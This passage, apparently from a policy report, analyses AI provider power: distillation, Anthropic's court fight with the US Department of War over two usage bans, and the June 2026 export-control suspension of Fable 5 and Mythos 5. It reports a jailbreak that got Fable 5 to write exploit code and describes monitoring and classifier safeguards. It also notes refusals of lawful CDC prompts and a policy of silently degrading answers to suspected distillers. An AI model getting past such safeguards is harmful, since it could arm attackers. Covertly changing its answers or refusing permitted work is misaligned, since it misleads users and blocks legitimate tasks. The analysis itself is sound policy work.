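Many users do not need the newest abilities. Mozilla finds that for tasks of under eight hours, either an open-weight or a hosted model will do. Catalini expects that once a model is good enough for a firm's work, cost and control will matter more than extra ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. A hosted provider has little power over that kind of work and the most power over users who want what only the newest models can do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the best hosted models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

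Open weights also undermine restrictions that all hosted providers share, because users can switch to an open model that lacks them, and nobody can withdraw that model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, only to trusted defenders. The defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The restriction was useful only until GLM-5.3 offered strong abilities of the same kind to anyone, which happened within about five months, according to Fasano and colleagues.

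### Distillation

Hosting a model keeps its weights secret but does not fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. By refusing to sell its machines, United Shoe Machinery could stop rivals from taking them apart. The provider of a hosted model has less protection, because rivals can train their models on the answers it sells.

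Providers can ban distillation in their terms and close the accounts of those who do it. But each question may look like an ordinary customer's, and a developer distilling a model can spread its questions over many accounts. Forkast mentions Anthropic's public accusations about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected that it changed the model's behaviour without telling users. A provider that uses such a measure will also give worse answers to some honest customers, because it has to guess who is distilling.

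The US government has treated distillation as a threat to national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

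Chinese officials had reportedly responded in talks that July by defending distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). The technique is common, and American developers have learned from Chinese models too. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model, Inkling. However, Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to build competitors with its models. The Chinese defence does not address the charge of using false accounts to get around that ban.

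Officials and developers also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, credits research and efficiency, which she says the company had to focus on because it lacked computing power. All of these sources have a stake in their account or only partial knowledge.

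The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. American hosted models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer that trains on their answers would have few good examples. But three months later, the version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of Moonshot's hacking tasks, up from 33.3 percent for K3. Moonshot evidently had another way to teach the skill or had found a way to get the examples. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers keep up, but neither government has published strong enough evidence to show that it is the main reason they do.

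Distillation also gives providers a reason to sell less. Any customer might be collecting answers for a rival, so wide access to a hosted model can improve its substitutes. A provider that wanted to protect its lead could delay a release or serve only customers it trusts, but it would give up revenue that Barnett expects to keep providers dependent on the public.

### Who can run a large open model

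A large open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes ten of them, and running the model takes more. The newer B300 has about twice the memory, so five are enough to hold the weights.

These chips are unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and the remaining 18 percent to all other countries. American chip controls can therefore limit who runs an open model, though not who downloads it.

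A hospital without its own chips can pay a cloud company to run the model, and that company can read its requests or close its account. But several companies can host the same weights. Epoch AI's records include versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 run by American companies. If one host turned the hospital away, it could get an identical model from another, so s would be almost equal to V. The hosts would have real power over the hospital only if they all refused it, or if a government ordered them to.

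Small models need no host. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. Nobody can cut off their access or see what they photograph, but a model that fits on a phone can do far less than Kimi K3.

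## Claude in the US military: the dispute over permitted uses

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still be unable to see how a customer uses the model. Anthropic supplied the US military with versions of Claude that ran on government systems, where the company could not read requests or switch the model off. Its terms still banned two uses, and when Anthropic refused to drop those bans in February 2026, the government barred it from military work and tried to cut it off from much of its other business.

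### From Claude Gov to the deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

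Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

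In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, another Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the Department and its contractors "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

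Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them. On autonomous warfare, he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might remove the objection to autonomous warfare but would make the one to surveillance more serious. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

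Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose government systems to spying or sabotage. He would also stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency.

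Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That would have imposed a duty to serve on Anthropic, as state commissions did on electric utilities, but for a single customer and on that customer's terms. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to drop the bans.

### Penalties far larger than the contract

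On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were ending their use of Claude.

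On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The agreement with the Department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times that. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the measures. One partner switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

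A private customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually threaten only to stop its own purchases. When Rockefeller fought the Pennsylvania Railroad, he could withhold his own oil but had no authority over anyone else's freight. The US government could also threaten Anthropic's sales to other companies, because so many of them sell to the military.

Hegseth's announcement implied more legal authority than the government had. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*, the Justice Department also told Lin that the designation she was reviewing left contractors free to use Claude on work for other customers. But contractors had begun reconsidering their ties to Anthropic before they heard this. On 26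 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth had required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei was not a neutral critic, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. If the safety layer can stop requests, it may restrict the military more effectively than Anthropic's bans did, because a block works even if nobody monitors use.

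### What Anthropic could see and change

Anthropic protects commercial Claude against misuse in three ways. Only part of this protection carried over to Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot intervene |
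| Usage policy | Bans a range of uses | Bans fewer uses, but always included the two in dispute |

Restrictions on the commercial version of Claude had already affected a government agency in 2025, when the model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin saw no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem. Even so, the CDC had needed the developer's help to use Claude for a lawful purpose.

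The Department depended much less on Anthropic than Ukraine did on SpaceX, which could slow Ukraine's drones in flight. Once Anthropic had handed a Claude Gov model to the Department or one of its main contractors, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also could not update a model the way a software company updates a program. It had to train a new one, which the Department and outside cloud companies tested before approving it for use. The two bans were therefore purely contractual.

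The Department based its designation on a four-page memorandum of 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it could do neither, and the government offered no evidence in reply. Its lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

### A ban that Anthropic could hardly check

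Such a ban has almost no force by this yardstick. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the Department and the best rival model is worth 95. If Anthropic has a 2 percent chance of discovering a forbidden use, the Department's expected loss each time it breaks the ban is 2 percent of the difference, or 0.1. A built-in block would be stronger, because the Department would accept it rather than switch models if the blocked use were worth less than 5.

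Even 0.1 overstates the immediate risk, because Anthropic could not take back a model it had delivered, only refuse to supply the next one. Suppose both companies' new models improve by 2.5 a month. A month after the refusal, the Department is still running its old Claude, worth 100, while a new one would be worth 102.5, so it has lost 2.5. After two months, the rival's newest model is also worth 100. From then on, the Department can switch to the rival and stay 5 behind Anthropic's newest model. The Department's loss therefore starts at zero and never exceeds the gap between the two companies' models, apart from the cost of switching.

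The Department nevertheless went to great lengths to remove the bans. One reason may be that Anthropic could learn about a forbidden use without seeing any prompts. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects his complaint to news reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

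A surveillance programme covering millions of people would involve many officials and contractors, any of whom might talk, so Anthropic would be more likely to hear about it than about a single query. The Department's lawyers and contractors might also have obeyed the bans simply because they were in the contract. The yardstick leaves out this possibility because it assumes a user who breaks any rule they benefit from breaking.

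Michael also objected to how exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions. But a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an operation, even if the supplier would probably agree.

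### The district court: an open refusal is not sabotage

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The designation she reviewed was made under section 3252 of military procurement law. Congress passed the section after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to Lawfare. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this meant covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

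She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less drastic measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. These positions are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because an unreliable supplier does the most harm when its product is essential. But on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which is harder to reconcile with calling the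 company a danger. In April the government also discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, though it suspended Mythos 5 in June by a separate order.

The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to the Department's business. Lin repeatedly said that the Department could choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully.

### The appeals court: control through the next version

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

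CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that much of the ruling depended on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, and neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he held that only its actions mattered.

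Katsas had already set the kill switch aside at the hearing in May (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In the opinion, he reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". The court also noted that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

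The majority was right that a developer can influence how a model is used even without access to it after delivery. Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to refuse a task that the contract forbids but does almost nothing to prevent. Moonshot similarly limited use by leaving some hacking skills out of every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But Anthropic could not make the Department install the new version. The Department could test it, reject it and keep the old one, which would not get any worse. The Department would fall behind only if it had no other source of new models, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Department had many. Better substitutes therefore reduce the control a developer has through the next version, as the example with the two rival models shows.

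The government also feared changes that its tests would miss. Its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Rao calls the technology "a fundamental black box" in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is reasonable because testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model might receive. But it applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others.

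The remaining disagreement was about trust. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Distrust of a company is a good reason to buy from another one, but it is weak evidence that the company would secretly tamper with its product.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

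Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. Under the majority's definition, almost any supplier that can enforce a limit on its product could count as a supply chain risk once the Department objects to the limit.

### Two statutes and a request for rehearing

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the two designations relied on different legal powers.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
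|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they may do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate |
| Court that ruled | District court in California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can hear these cases |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

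The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The difference may be partly because Lin was also reviewing the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, both of which went far beyond choosing a supplier.

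The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before penalising it. The D.C. Circuit thought any mistake was harmless, because the Department later sent its supporting materials, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision.

Anthropic therefore remains shut out of the Department's systems, although Lin's ruling stops most other agencies from enforcing the president's ban. Michael posted on 3 September that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was correct about the designation under the 2018 Act. MeriTalk reported that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation in April, when the court weighed the "relatively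 contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

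### Who should decide

The government's main argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove a company's chief executive. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise said that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks of new technology. A defender of the government could add that if the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress, not a supplier, should change it.

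In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute argues on practical grounds that the military faces uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. Contractors add to this uncertainty because they build Claude into their own products, so the Department could be bound by Anthropic's terms in a system it bought from someone else.

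Anthropic claimed only that it could decline to sell Claude for two purposes, one of which it believed the model could not perform safely. It did not claim a right to direct military operations, and Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A developer often knows more than its customers about how its model fails, but it cannot act on that knowledge if the government can force it to drop limits on use or ruin it for keeping them.

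These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government can decide how to fight and buy from suppliers that accept its terms, while a company that objects can give up the sale. The positions would conflict directly if the military needed Claude and no other model could replace it, which is when the Defense Production Act would matter. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests this was not the case in February 2026.

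The Department could fairly insist on removing Claude completely from military systems instead of checking every product. But the concern about contractors does not justify barring them from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government had ordinary ways to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

Anthropic's bans applied only to its own models. OpenAI was ready to supply the military within hours, so Anthropic's refusal probably had more effect on which company's models the Department used than on what it could do with them.

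## The June 2026 order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer in the world because of a letter from the Commerce Department. The department could not switch the models off itself, but it had legal authority over the company. Anthropic can withdraw its commercial models in an evening because they are hosted, but it could not switch off the Claude models it had delivered to the US military.

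### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, who were to find flaws in important software and fix them before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

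Anthropic chose the members and kept most of their names private. An electric utility with a duty to serve could not have chosen its customers. According to a source in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one member was the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The US administration had earlier opposed wider civilian access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government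 on the expansion but made the final choice itself.

The same day, the White House published an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for new models. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to identify "trusted partners" for early access. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria.

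### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5, released to the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing members. A person close to the company told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before it could export either model or give any foreign national access to it. The restriction covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's staff, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

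Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department imposes this requirement through an "is informed" letter to a single company, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

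Anthropic cut off Americans even though Lutnick had not ordered it to. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. SpaceX could shut out Russian terminals in Ukraine and keep the others running because Ukraine had given it a list. Anthropic had no such list, so it had to cut off all users to exclude some of them immediately.

### The jailbreak and the government's case

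The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after it refused. But Freifeld's source said the administration contacted Anthropic on the same Friday that it sent the letter. If that was the first contact, the company had less than a day to respond.

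Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

These tests are good evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but weaker evidence about the next one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic thought someone would probably get past all of them eventually. The government's worry was therefore reasonable, but it applied to any model with similar abilities, and the government reportedly had no plans at first to restrict the others.

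According to Parameter, Semafor reported that the order stemmed partly from intelligence that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If true, this would be a stronger reason for the order than the Amazon report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, was asked at a House committee in July whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He replied that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

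### What customers lost

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. The disruption was worse for companies whose products had already switched to Fable 5, in some cases automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check whether their internal tools and sales systems might still send requests to the suspended models. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, and Anthropic had to restore the model on those platforms afterwards.

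Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which seems exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Competitors that used the model had lost it too, so Legion could fall behind only those that relied on other AI developers' models.

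Legion made a better point about timing when it argued that companies cannot recover what they lose during a suspension. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of those days, more than a fifth of the time.

### Permission for some users, then for all

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 institutions were approved, including government agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the public still had no access to it, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

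The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI described the limit as a "short-term step" towards a wider release. When the government restricts one developer, customers can turn to another, so the request to OpenAI made the restriction on Anthropic more effective. In the yardstick's terms, the request lowered s for anyone who wanted the newest abilities.

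The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, slightly more restricted than before. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It succeeded more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often, and Opus 4.8 handled those instead.

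Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The executive order had not required such approval.

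| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with the government |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, reportedly with government approval |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A few Glasswing members | Anthropic |
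| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic cut off everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organisations | The government |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, after the government lifted its controls |

Kessler told the committee that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the executive order's voluntary process, and that companies now knew this. This threat makes the process much less voluntary, and companies have reason to believe it because the government has already carried it out once.

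### Models on government systems

The shutdown also interrupted the government's work. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use the model came through Glasswing. Lutnick's restriction applied only to foreign nationals, so American analysts presumably lost access because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

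A second source told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The order named only the two new models, and Anthropic had no technical means of disabling the Claude Gov models it had already delivered. The order therefore seems to have affected agencies that used the hosted service, but there is no sign that it disabled any copy the government held itself.

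### Whether access is an export

American export law covers "technology" as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks a model's weights best fit the law's definition of technology. But users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the department had to treat using a model as a release of the technology behind it.

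The department had previously taken a different view, advising in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. In November the department restricted rented computing power by attaching a licence requirement to the chips, which are clearly goods.

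The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, but the law does not treat handing over object code as releasing the source.

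Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify barring all foreigners only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the answers, which was in dispute.

The order was also far broader than one of its legal bases, a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries. The order applied worldwide and covered Canadian programmers. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for new controls on emerging technology. Kessler later said no review by other agencies was required.

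The digital-rights group EFF objected to the order on free-speech grounds and argued that the government had singled out Anthropic while leaving comparable models alone. In the 1990s, EFF had fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. That precedent fits hosted models only loosely, because the encryption cases were about people who wanted to publish their code, and Anthropic keeps its weights secret. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, especially because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was still in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use, publicly celebrated the order.

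Rozenshtein warned that a long suspension could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and that barring foreign employees from the models they work on would make them harder to recruit. The second letter solved the immediate problem for Anthropic's staff, but customers abroad had already seen how quickly they could lose access to a model.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In July, House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The act would probably not have authorized the June order, because Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm.

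### Responses abroad

The users who lost access included the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at a G7 summit in France soon afterwards. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

Europe already had plans to rely less on American companies. The European Commission had announced a package that included a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure and a strategy to develop open-source tools. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans of this size take months to prepare, so the June order more likely strengthened the case for them than prompted them. The plans had also only been announced, and a new European model would probably need American-designed chips,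 which Washington can also restrict.

RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Foreign customers could turn to such models, but these examples don't show that the order caused any of them to switch. Chinese developers could benefit from the order without changing their plans. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, but both were probably well under way before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

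Allies' access did not fully recover. According to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners and declined to give it to the UK institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations got it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model either. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on the UK institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

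A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington might have protected the UK institute in June, but not necessarily in September, when Anthropic reportedly made the decision itself.

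## AI companies as users of their own models

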